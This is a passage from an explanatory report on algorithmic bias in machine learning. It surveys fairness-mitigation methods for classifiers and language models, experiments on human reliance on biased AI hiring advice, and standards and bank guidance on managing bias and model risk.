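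*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested reweighting on 32 prediction tasks. On average, the favoured group's selection rate fell from 48.9% to 44.6% and the other group's rose from 34.8% to 38.5%, which narrowed the gap from about 14 percentage points to 6.

### Adding fairness to the training objective

Ordinary training looks for the model settings, written *θ*, that give the smallest average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. A developer can add a penalty for unequal treatment, so that training minimises

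(1/*n*) Σ loss(*f<sub>θ</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*) + *λ* × |SR<sub>A</sub>(*θ*) − SR<sub>B</sub>(*θ*)|.

Here *f<sub>θ</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the prediction for person *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is that person's label, and SR is a group's selection rate. The alternative is to use a constraint, minimising the average loss only among models whose gap in selection rates is at most a limit *ε*. Both methods produce a single model that does not need an applicant's group as an input when it makes a decision.

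The number *λ* sets how heavily training penalizes a gap. The current tool is wrong about 18% of applicants and has a gap of 0.25. Suppose another model is wrong about 20% and has a gap of 0.10. If the error rate serves as the loss and *λ* is 0.1, the two models score 0.205 and 0.210, so training favors the current tool, which has the lower score. If *λ* is 0.2, they score 0.230 and 0.220, so training favors the fairer model. Whoever chooses *λ* has to judge how many extra mistakes to accept for a smaller gap, because the right value can't be derived mathematically.

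In adversarial training, a second model is trained to infer each person's group from the first model's predictions. The first model is penalized whenever the second is accurate, and training continues until the second model does no better than chance.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The third kind of method changes the score an applicant needs and leaves the trained model as it is. Suppose the employer lowers the cut-off for B to let in the 40 people just below it, 16 of whom are qualified.

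| | One cut-off | Lower cut-off for B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from A | 300 | 300 |
| Selected from B | 100 | 140 |
| True positive rate in A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate in B | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Precision in B | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mistakes in both groups | 180 | 188 |

Qualified people in both groups now have the same chance of an interview, and accuracy has fallen only from 82.0% to 81.2%. But the employer has to hold 40 more interviews, 24 of them with unqualified people.

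Researchers widely assumed that a method this simple could not be the best one, and published many elaborate alternatives. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the assumption by training 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from a US census survey. They allowed each model some inequality in error rates, up to a limit *r*:

|P(selected | label *y*, group *a*) − P(selected | label *y*, group *b*)| ≤ *r*, for both labels and every pair of groups.

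For each census dataset, they took the most accurate of 1,000 models, chosen without regard to fairness, and gave it separate thresholds. At every value of *r*, this model matched or beat all the others, including those that used fairness methods before or during training. One of the better in-training methods also took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were flawed in two ways. They often required exact equality from the threshold method but only approximate equality from its rivals. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a rival could perform better just by starting from more accurate scores. Hardt helped invent the threshold method, so he had a stake in the result, but the experiment was large and the code is public. The experiment covers only data in tables, and only the goal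 of equal error rates. The threshold method requires the employer to know each applicant's group when making the decision.

### How reliable the improvements are

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods on eight common tasks. The methods improved fairness in 46% of scenarios but made both fairness and performance worse in 25%. Performance fell in 42% to 66% of scenarios, depending on how it was measured. No method was best in every scenario, so developers have to test a method on their own system rather than rely on its published results.

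If a developer applies a fairness method, retrains the model once and finds a smaller gap in selection rates between groups, the change may be due to chance. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained thousands of models by the same procedure on different random splits of the same data. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. To account for such variation, Chen and colleagues ran every method 20 times on fresh splits and counted only statistically significant changes.

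The choice of test data is another weakness. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting these methods, reports that three of the most popular datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit) are unsuitable for comparing the methods. Chen and colleagues used all three among their five datasets.

### Levelling down

The employer in the hiring example can equalise the true positive rates with slightly fewer mistakes by admitting only the top 20 of those 40 people in B, nine of whom are qualified, and dropping the 32 lowest-scoring people selected from A, 18 of whom are qualified. Both rates are then 0.74, and the tool makes 186 mistakes instead of 188. A program designed to equalise the rates with the fewest mistakes will produce this result. But 18 qualified people in A and seven in B lose interviews they would have had if the employer had simply lowered the cut-off for B.

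*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. This happens because most methods are designed to preserve accuracy. Changing the decisions about which a model is least confident reduces accuracy the least, and both groups include such decisions.

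One example is a tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Once the false alarms become too many, the developers can still close any remaining gap by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk. This last step doesn't help Black patients, and it causes the tool to miss cancers in some white patients.

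Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (whose sample used reweighting), and found that both closed gaps between groups partly by making results worse for the better-off group. The usual reports give only the size of the gap, so they would not have revealed these losses.

Sometimes the better-off group must lose for the other group to gain. If the employer can hold only 400 interviews, every extra one for B means one fewer for A. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in most methods for tabular data. Across 256 combinations of method and task, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% and the favoured group's fell in 52%. They call this a zero-sum trade-off, and reserve "leveling down" for cases where the disadvantaged group does not benefit.

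When one of the strongest methods was applied to the disadvantaged group alone, that group kept its gains and the favoured group lost nothing, although larger gaps remained. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.3, which is possible only where more places are available.

Fairness methods have done worse in image recognition. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested existing methods on photos of celebrities and found that they reduced accuracy even for the worst-off group. This happened because a large neural network can learn to label every training photo correctly. Its training error is then zero for every group, so a fairness constraint has nothing to correct. The gaps appear only on new photos, and the methods narrowed them by making the model worse overall.

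Zietlow and colleagues had more success when they generated varied extra images for whichever group the model was performing worst on at the time. In their largest test, with four groups, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In a smaller test with two groups, accuracy rose slightly both overall and for the worse-off group. However, the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected the improvement.

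They recommend judging a model by its error rate for the worst-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly propose a minimum that every group must reach. For instance, the cancer tool might have to find at least 85% of future cases in each group. Someone still has to choose the minimum, but a developer can no longer meet the target by making the tool worse for white patients.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

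A US disparate impact case can depend on whether there is an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. Machine learning may make such an alternative easy to produce, because many models are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity. For example, another hiring tool might also make 180 mistakes but select 280 people from A and 130 from B, which would raise the impact ratio from 0.50 to 0.70.

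*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that developers who make some effort can almost certainly find a model that discriminates less than the one they started with, though finding the least discriminatory of all is hard. Employers might object that groups with different base rates make a gap unavoidable. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when this is true. They define a tool's usefulness as its overall true positive rate minus *k* times its false positive rate, where *k* reflects how costly false positives are. A rule with equal selection rates can be at least as useful as the existing tool whenever the tool's usefulness is no higher than

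*U*\* = 1 − min[*n*<sub>A</sub>/*n*<sub>q</sub>, *k* × *n*<sub>B</sub>/*n*<sub>u</sub>] × (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>),

where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the sizes of the groups, *n*<sub>q</sub> and *n*<sub>u</sub> are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the base rates, with A's the higher.

For the hiring tool, with *k* = 1, the limit is 0.86 and the tool's usefulness is 0.62. A rule could reach that limit by selecting all 420 qualified people and 80 unqualified people from B. It would choose half of each group and make 80 mistakes, compared with the tool's 180. Differing base rates therefore do not justify the tool's gap. But only someone who already knew who was qualified could apply that rule, so the theorem does not show that a better model is achievable.

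Laufer and colleagues repeatedly searched up to 100 models for the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, then checked it on another. On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the gap shrank by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Usefulness rose for one type and fell for another. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with little disparity to begin with, no reduction was statistically significant.

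The separate check matters because a rule that memorised the right answers could look perfect on old data and be worthless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask what results one could reasonably expect from the alternative in future. They also found that the search often passed over the model that turned out least discriminatory on new data, which is a reason not to punish a company merely for rejecting a model that later looks better.

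A company also needs to know when it may stop. Hays and colleagues compare the expected benefit of training one more model with its cost, and stop when

expected further reduction in the gap ≤ (cost of training one model) / (value of reducing the gap by one unit).

Nobody knows the expected reduction in advance, so their procedure calculates an upper bound from the models trained so far. A company could show this bound to a court as evidence that it had searched enough. In their experiments, after about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so such a search would cost almost nothing. However, each of their datasets had only 3,000 records. Lenders may train on millions, which makes each model more expensive and probably makes the models more alike.

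### When the remedy is itself disparate treatment

Suppose one applicant from group A and one from group B both score just below the original cut-off. If the employer lowers the cut-off for B, only the applicant from B gets an interview, solely because of group membership. As Laufer and colleagues explain, explicitly taking a protected characteristic into account can count as disparate treatment, so a method that reduces disparate impact can expose an employer to a disparate treatment claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison may therefore be the hardest to use lawfully in American hiring.

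Reweighting and fairness penalties carry less risk than separate thresholds for each group, because they use group membership only in training and the finished model applies one rule to everybody. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a model that can infer someone's group from other features may learn to hold the groups to different standards. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that several methods do implicitly what separate thresholds do openly.

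Searching for a less discriminatory model is further from disparate treatment, because none of the candidate models needs group membership as an input or a fairness term in its training. The developer uses group data only to choose among them. This is largely why the method appeals to American companies, though its gains in experiments have been modest.

### Reducing bias in language models

A language model produces text for many purposes, and the company that uses it often cannot retrain it. Developers can try to reduce bias by filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected examples or human ratings), adding instructions to the prompt, or editing the model's internal representations.

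Filtering can remove hateful text before a model learns from it, but it can also remove writing by the people the hatred targets, as Deas and colleagues found with African American Language. Fine-tuning can improve what a model says openly but leave less visible bias in place. Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models' statements about Black people more positive without removing the prejudice against African American English.

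The easiest method is to tell a model not to discriminate, but such instructions did not prevent the 12-point gaps that Karvonen and Marks found with realistic hiring prompts.

Karvonen and Marks had better results with editing. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers can compare the lists for texts that differ only in the race or sex they suggest, and so find a direction, *v*, along which the two sets differ. While the model is running, they replace *h* with

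*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *mv*,

where *v* has length 1 and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups. If CVs with white-sounding names average 2 along this direction and those with Black-sounding names average 6, the edit sets all of them to 4. The rest of the model then has little information about race from that direction. Karvonen and Marks found their directions with simple artificial examples, yet the edit also worked on the realistic hiring prompts. It usually brought the gap below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5, with little loss of ability.

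This is good evidence that a method's gain can hold outside the setting where researchers developed it, though both settings involved hiring decisions. The edit requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial chatbots seldom have. It also targets signals of race and sex, so a model that marks down applicants for employment gaps could continue to do so.

Gains on standard bias tests are weak evidence that a model has become less biased, because such tests poorly predicted bias in the realistic writing tasks that Lum and colleagues used. A developer who fine-tunes a model until its score improves may not have reduced bias in the stories or references it writes.

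### What ISO/IEC TS 12791 catalogues

The main international catalogue of these methods is ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a technical specification with the number TS 12791. ISO publishes it jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and it appeared in October 2024. Its scope is systems that sort cases into classes or predict a number, such as the hiring tool. The final draft, which ISO/IEC put to a vote that June, arranges the treatments by stage of the lifecycle:

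| Stage | Main treatments |
|---|---|
| Inception | Identify the people whom bias could affect; document data sources; set measurable limits on errors before testing; choose the techniques |
| Design and development | Justify the input features and look for proxies; check annotators' work; consider rebalancing the data; consider changes to the model or its output |
| Verification and validation | Check data quality for each group at risk; test the model on separate data; test the whole system, with users where appropriate |
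| Operation and monitoring | Watch for changes in users, data and social norms; check that earlier treatments still work; repeat the tests when needed |
| Disposal | Keep the records and data that an investigation of past bias would need |

In their draft, ISO/IEC list techniques for reducing bias in data, including better collection, filtering, and changing the number of examples from a class. For training, they list constraints, an objective that combines accuracy with a measure of bias, adversarial training, separate models for different groups, and a search through many candidate models. For models that someone else has already trained, they list fine-tuning, moderation of the output, ready-made answers to sensitive questions, and instructions to avoid stereotypes. They also suggest testing generative systems with prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and with very short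 prompts such as "leader", although the draft's treatments are meant for classification and regression.

Some of this is mandatory for an organisation that claims to follow the specification. It must set its tolerances before evaluating the system, explain any difference in accuracy between groups, and consider adjusting training data it finds to be biased. If the data do not record who belongs to a group at risk, it must add that information for testing wherever the group is identifiable. A lender could therefore leave sex out of its credit model and still check the results for men and women.

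The draft does not specify how large a difference is acceptable or rank the techniques by how well they work. Its statement that raising decision thresholds tends to give more people a positive outcome would mislead a careless reader. The statement is true for a lender who refuses applicants with a high predicted risk of default. But in the hiring tool, where a high score gets someone an interview, raising the threshold would lead to fewer interviews.

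## How people and organisations add or reduce bias

A fairer model improves outcomes only if people give it a sensible task and use its output well. These human factors are the third problem area in SP 1270.

### Choices made before anyone gathers data

Schwartz and colleagues argue that pre-design choices can reflect an organisation's systemic biases and the decision-maker's limited viewpoint. In the hiring example, a personnel manager might say that the company gets too many applications to read, and buy a tool that rejects applicants. A woman who works there might say that managers give men the best assignments, which no screening tool would change.

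Whoever defines the task also decides whose losses count. The lower cut-off for group B from the previous section adds 40 interviews, 24 with unqualified people and 16 with qualified ones. If a wasted interview counts as a loss of one unit and a missed qualified applicant as a loss of *c* units, the change is worthwhile when 16*c* is more than 24, or *c* is above 1.5. An employer with plenty of other good applicants might set *c* at 1 and keep the old cut-off, and the tool would then pass a test that uses the employer's values. The applicants who miss out on a job lose far more than the price of an interview, but they have no say in setting *c*.

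Sometimes the better decision is not to use AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026) describes MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to look for fraud in unemployment benefits. MiDAS was wrong in 85% of its fraud determinations. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that an organisation write down the real-world value it expects from a system and review that expectation later. Without such a record, people treat the money already spent as a reason to continue, which psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy.

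### Automation bias, selective adherence and scores as cover

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence gives reason to doubt it. For example, a recruiter might read an excellent CV but reject the applicant because a screening tool gave them a low score, so the company acts on the tool's mistake.

Selective adherence means taking advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it when it does not. It can create a disparity that the tool did not have. Suppose a tool gives low scores to 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 20 of the 100 in each group are strong candidates. A recruiter who rereads half of the applications from the first group and a tenth of those from the second will find about ten strong candidates in the first group and two in the second. A test of the tool alone would show no difference between the groups.

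Schwartz and colleagues warn that experts may rely on a system's apparent objectivity to ease the pressure of making a subjective decision, or to justify prejudices they do not know they have. This is hard to detect afterwards because the file will contain a score that supports the decision.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for the first two habits in three experiments. In the first, members of the public saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. In the second, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and there was again no significant difference between advice from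 a machine and advice from a person.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. It found no selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they may also differ from the public in other ways.

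Court records from Kentucky show that judges used a risk score unequally. A 2011 law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

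Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied the same problem in online experiments with ordinary people instead of judges. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), participants who saw an algorithm's advice still predicted defendants' behaviour less accurately than the algorithm did alone. The advice also led to higher risk predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. A later experiment with 2,140 people, published in 2021, simulated bail hearings and government home improvement loans. Advice made predictions more accurate, but it also changed how much weight people gave to risk, which increased the racial disparity in simulated detention by 1.9% and reduced government aid by 8.3%.

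### Experiments with biased hiring advice

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether such reviewers would catch racial bias. They recruited 528 people online and gave them job descriptions, each with five male candidates. Two were white, two were from another racial group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was plainly unqualified. The four qualified candidates had CVs of similar quality. Participants had four minutes to choose three people for interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. They first chose without AI, then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The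 moderate levels imitated bias the researchers had measured in real language models.

The researchers analysed 1,526 of these choices. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, they estimated the following:

| AI advice | Share of advice favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
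| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted the advice only when its bias was severe, and then only slightly. Even those who thought the advice was poor or unimportant sometimes followed it. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task common in unconscious bias training. This seemed to raise their selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

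The design gave participants little reason to disagree with the AI. The four candidates were about equally good, so any choice was defensible, and the bias was visible only across many sets of candidates. A real reviewer who handles one vacancy at a time has the same difficulty seeing the bias. But professional recruiters may be more willing to trust their own judgement than people recruited online.

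*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The researchers first had 528 other people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan, and trained models to predict the results. Each professional then chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. A third of the professionals had no AI advice, a third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "fair" model that did not.

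Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. Advice from the fair model removed their preference for women but not for Germans. The generic model strongly favoured men, and professionals who saw its advice discriminated against women. The researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as much as others followed the fair model's.

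The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its ratings. Still, this small influence on each decision was enough to reverse the gender gap. The professionals' own preferences mattered about as much with AI as without it, so the fair model did not help them discriminate more precisely, which the researchers had feared it might do.

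In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance and showing decision-makers data on their own record and possible biases.

### When recruiters corrected the AI

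A large field study had a more encouraging result. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, Jobindex's system recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can check this list before making their own searches, or skip it. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men:

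| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI alone (the top of its list) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all choices | 0.85 |
| – their choices from the list | 0.79 |
| – their choices from later searches | 0.88 |

The recruiters partly corrected the AI's bias, both when they chose from its list and when they searched further. Women were better represented among the CVs that recruiters gave more attention. For recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.69 among the CVs they saw in search results and 0.81 among the people they contacted.

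Recruiters chose whether to use the list for each vacancy, partly based on the vacancy's industry and difficulty, instead of being assigned at random, so some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the jobs. The ratios also compare everyone in the database, not only people qualified for a given vacancy, so they combine bias with differences in the work that men and women look for. Kaya works for Jobindex. Still, the improvement from 0.70 to 0.85 is large, and the recruiters were doing their normal work.

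Several conditions may explain why these recruiters corrected the AI while Wilson's participants copied it. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender, and recruiters could look beyond the AI's list. The candidates also differed in quality, which gave recruiters reasons to disagree with the ranking. Wilson's participants saw names that signalled race and could choose only among the five people they were shown. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

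It can also be hard to tell whether a reviewer helped. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging a decision as biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In the earlier hiring example, managers had wrongly recorded 60 qualified people in group B as unqualified. If a recruiter overrode the tool and interviewed one of them, that would look like a mistake according to the records.

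In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that promising human review makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. He argued that agencies should show evidence that their form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm. Schwartz and colleagues also say that relying on professionals later in the process is "not a viable approach".

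Another argument for keeping a person involved is that it makes someone accountable. *Better Together* (2025), an article on European AI law, separates this from the claim that human oversight reduces bias. An applicant can demand an explanation from a recruiter who missed the bias, but this is of limited use if the recruiter takes the blame for a tool that senior managers chose.

### What organisations can do before release

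Schwartz and colleagues want the organisation, not only the reviewer, to control bias. They recommend several measures but report no trial in which organisations that adopted one made less biased decisions than organisations that did not. The case for most of the measures therefore rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

In an impact assessment, an organisation writes down whom a system could harm, how, and what it will do to prevent this. This forces people to state risks they might prefer to ignore, and leaves a record for later investigators. The assessment fails when the organisation never repeats it. If the employer extends the hiring tool from interviews to promotions, the old assessment no longer describes the risks. It can also fail when the team that built the tool assesses its own work, because the team has an interest in a favourable answer and tends to look for evidence that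 supports one. Schwartz and colleagues recommend repeating assessments and involving people outside that team.

Organisations can consult the people a system will affect, preferably before deciding to build it. WIDE+'s *Online Roundtable Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025) describes sessions that FINDHR, a European project, held in seven countries with 167 people at increased risk of discrimination. Participants discussed their experiences of hiring with and without AI. Such discussions can reveal information missing from the data, such as why people have gaps in their employment. This doesn't show that consultation changes decisions, and an employer that has already bought a tool may make only minor changes, such as rewording a web page.

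The evidence on diverse teams is mixed. Schwartz and colleagues argue that developers with similar backgrounds make similar misjudgements, so a more diverse team should notice more problems. For example, if two reviewers each miss 30% of the faults in a system, the pair also misses 30% when they miss the same faults, but only 9% when their mistakes are unrelated.

In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Bo Cowgill, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's mathematical skill. Most of the bias in the predictions came from biased training data. Programs by women and by engineers from minority groups were no less biased than the others. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same errors, so averaging across groups improved the predictions.

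These results support mixing people who make different mistakes, but not expecting a Black or female engineer to write fairer code or to find everyone else's errors. Schwartz and colleagues say that relying on the demographic traits of staff to find problems is insufficient and may be unfair to those staff. They also ask for variety in expertise, including law, social science and the field where the system will be used. An experienced recruiter of any background might have told the engineers how managers arrive at their ratings.

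Human-centred design is a method for considering a system's users throughout development. The standard ISO 9241-210 describes it as a cycle in which designers study where and how people will use the system, set requirements, produce a design, test it with users and revise it. This can reveal problems that reweighting the data would not fix, such as an online assessment that an applicant with a disability cannot complete, or one that requires a reliable internet connection.

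Human-centred design can fail if designers define the user too narrowly. The user of a hiring tool is the recruiter, who may well prefer a short ranked list that saves time and discourages second thoughts. Applicants never operate the tool, so designers have to deliberately include them. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that research on fitting human-centred design into AI development is recent.

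### Monitoring and appeal after release

Monitoring means checking a system's results while people use it and alerting someone when the results change. It can catch problems that arise when new applicants differ from those in the training data, or when recruiters start using scores in a new way. Like tests before release, it requires data on which group each person belongs to.

Small samples make it hard to decide when to raise an alarm. Suppose 40 people from each of two groups apply every month, and a fair tool selects half of each group on average. By chance alone, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's in about three months out of ten. Staff who receive that many false alarms will probably stop investigating them. Pooling a year's data would make false alarms rare, but a real problem could then continue for months before anyone noticed it.

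Monitoring should cover the final decisions as well as the tool's output. In the example of selective adherence, the tool gave low scores to both groups equally, and only the recruiter's choices showed the disparity.

An appeal lets a person challenge a decision and ask a human to reconsider it. Colorado's legislature has also chosen this remedy. Appeals can correct individual mistakes and help developers find where a system goes wrong. Without an explanation, however, people may not know what to dispute, and a rejected job applicant may not know that a tool was involved. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of US credit law, which requires lenders to explain a refusal.

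Appeals help those who use them, and groups may use them at different rates. The hiring tool wrongly rejected 60 qualified people in group A and 40 in group B. If half of those in A and a quarter of those in B appeal, and all the appeals succeed, the employer will interview 30 more people from A and 10 more from B. The true positive rate rises from 0.80 to 0.90 in A and from 0.67 to 0.75 in B. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them grows from 0.13 to 0.15.

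### Challenge, records and responsibility

Someone inside the organisation must be able to say that a system is not good enough. Under "effective challenge", experts who did not build a model question its design and have enough authority to change it. Large organisations often divide the work into three lines of defence: one team develops the model, another manages its risks, and a third audits both. Schwartz and colleagues accept that this structure may be impractical for small firms, but still recommend a culture of serious questioning. Challenge fails when critics lack standing or when the company pays its developers for a quick release, so Schwartz and colleagues suggest linking pay and promotion to good risk management.

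Documentation gives the challengers something to examine. A standard template asks developers to explain how a model works, which biases they looked for and what they did about them. If an answer is missing, the developers may not have tested for that bias. The bias profile in the standard IEEE 7003-2024 is one such record. But documentation helps only if people read it and act on it. Many researchers used the two Kaggle datasets mentioned earlier even though information about their origin was missing. Schwartz and colleagues add that flagging possible bias for later users does not always help and can make outcomes worse.

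They also want a named person or team to be accountable for bias. Large consumer lenders, for example, often have a chief model risk officer. The reasoning is that staff will take bias seriously if their managers are accountable for it. One person cannot see everything, so each team needs a share of the responsibility. Accountability is weakest when an organisation describes a tool as mere "decision support" and so treats it as low risk, although the experiments with hiring advice show how closely people can follow a recommendation.

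Many of these measures come from banking. Schwartz and colleagues repeatedly cite SR 11-7, a letter on model risk that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued in April 2011. It was the source of effective challenge, accountable officers and tying incentives to risk control. Banks had a strong reason to take such guidance seriously because federal examiners inspect them. An ordinary employer that adopts the same practices has no examiner to check whether anyone really challenges its models.

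On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's earlier guidance for banks. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk, which Schwartz and colleagues cite in support of documentation.

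The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the main practices. Banks should still have clear responsibilities, documentation, monitoring after release, and independent experts who can challenge a model and get it changed. But the agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

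The revised interagency guidance on model risk management is of limited use for managing bias. It defines model risk as the possibility of adverse financial consequences and does not mention discrimination. A lender could therefore rate a model as low risk because little money is at stake, even if the model treats some applicants unfairly. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, though banks remain responsible for suitable controls on them. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for public information on how banks use AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

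## What the published standards ask an organisation to do

Four other publications give organisations more definite instructions than SP 1270 does: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027, and the standards ISO/IEC 42001 and IEEE 7003-2024. All four are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. They supplement ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), which catalogues technical treatments for bias.

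### NIST's risk management framework

NIST published version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023, ten months after SP 1270, on the instructions of Congress, and is now revising it. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as a resource for organisations of any size or sector. The framework keeps the main idea of SP 1270, calling AI systems "inherently socio-technical", and counts fairness among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It divides the work into four functions:

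- Govern: set policies, assign responsibility and build a culture that takes risk seriously. This applies to everything the organisation does with AI.
- Map: describe a system's purpose and setting, and work out whom it could affect and how.
- Measure: test for the risks that the mapping identified.
- Manage: decide which risks matter most, act on them, and keep watching.

A mistake in one function carries over into the next. If the employer in the hiring example maps the risks to women and ethnic minorities but forgets disabled applicants, nobody will test how the tool treats them.

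Bias has its own item, MEASURE 2.11. It is a single sentence, under which an organisation evaluates the fairness and bias it identified while mapping, and documents the results. The detail is in an online companion called the Playbook. In NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, MEASURE 2.11 has more than 20 suggested actions. An employer that followed the main ones would:

1. Name the possible harms, such as losing an interview, getting worse service or being stereotyped.
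2. Identify the groups at risk, including overlapping ones, with help from people in those groups.
3. Measure the harms with general metrics, such as demographic parity or equalised odds, and with metrics designed for the setting.
4. Look for causes in the data, including proxies such as postcodes.
5. Decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, and what to do if the difference is larger.
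6. Adjust the data, the training or the output.
7. Monitor the results and update the model.

NIST also suggests checking whether a system screens out disabled people, which a comparison of group averages can miss. It warns that removing harmful bias does not necessarily make a system fair. A tool could make balanced predictions across groups and still be unusable for someone with a disability or a poor internet connection.

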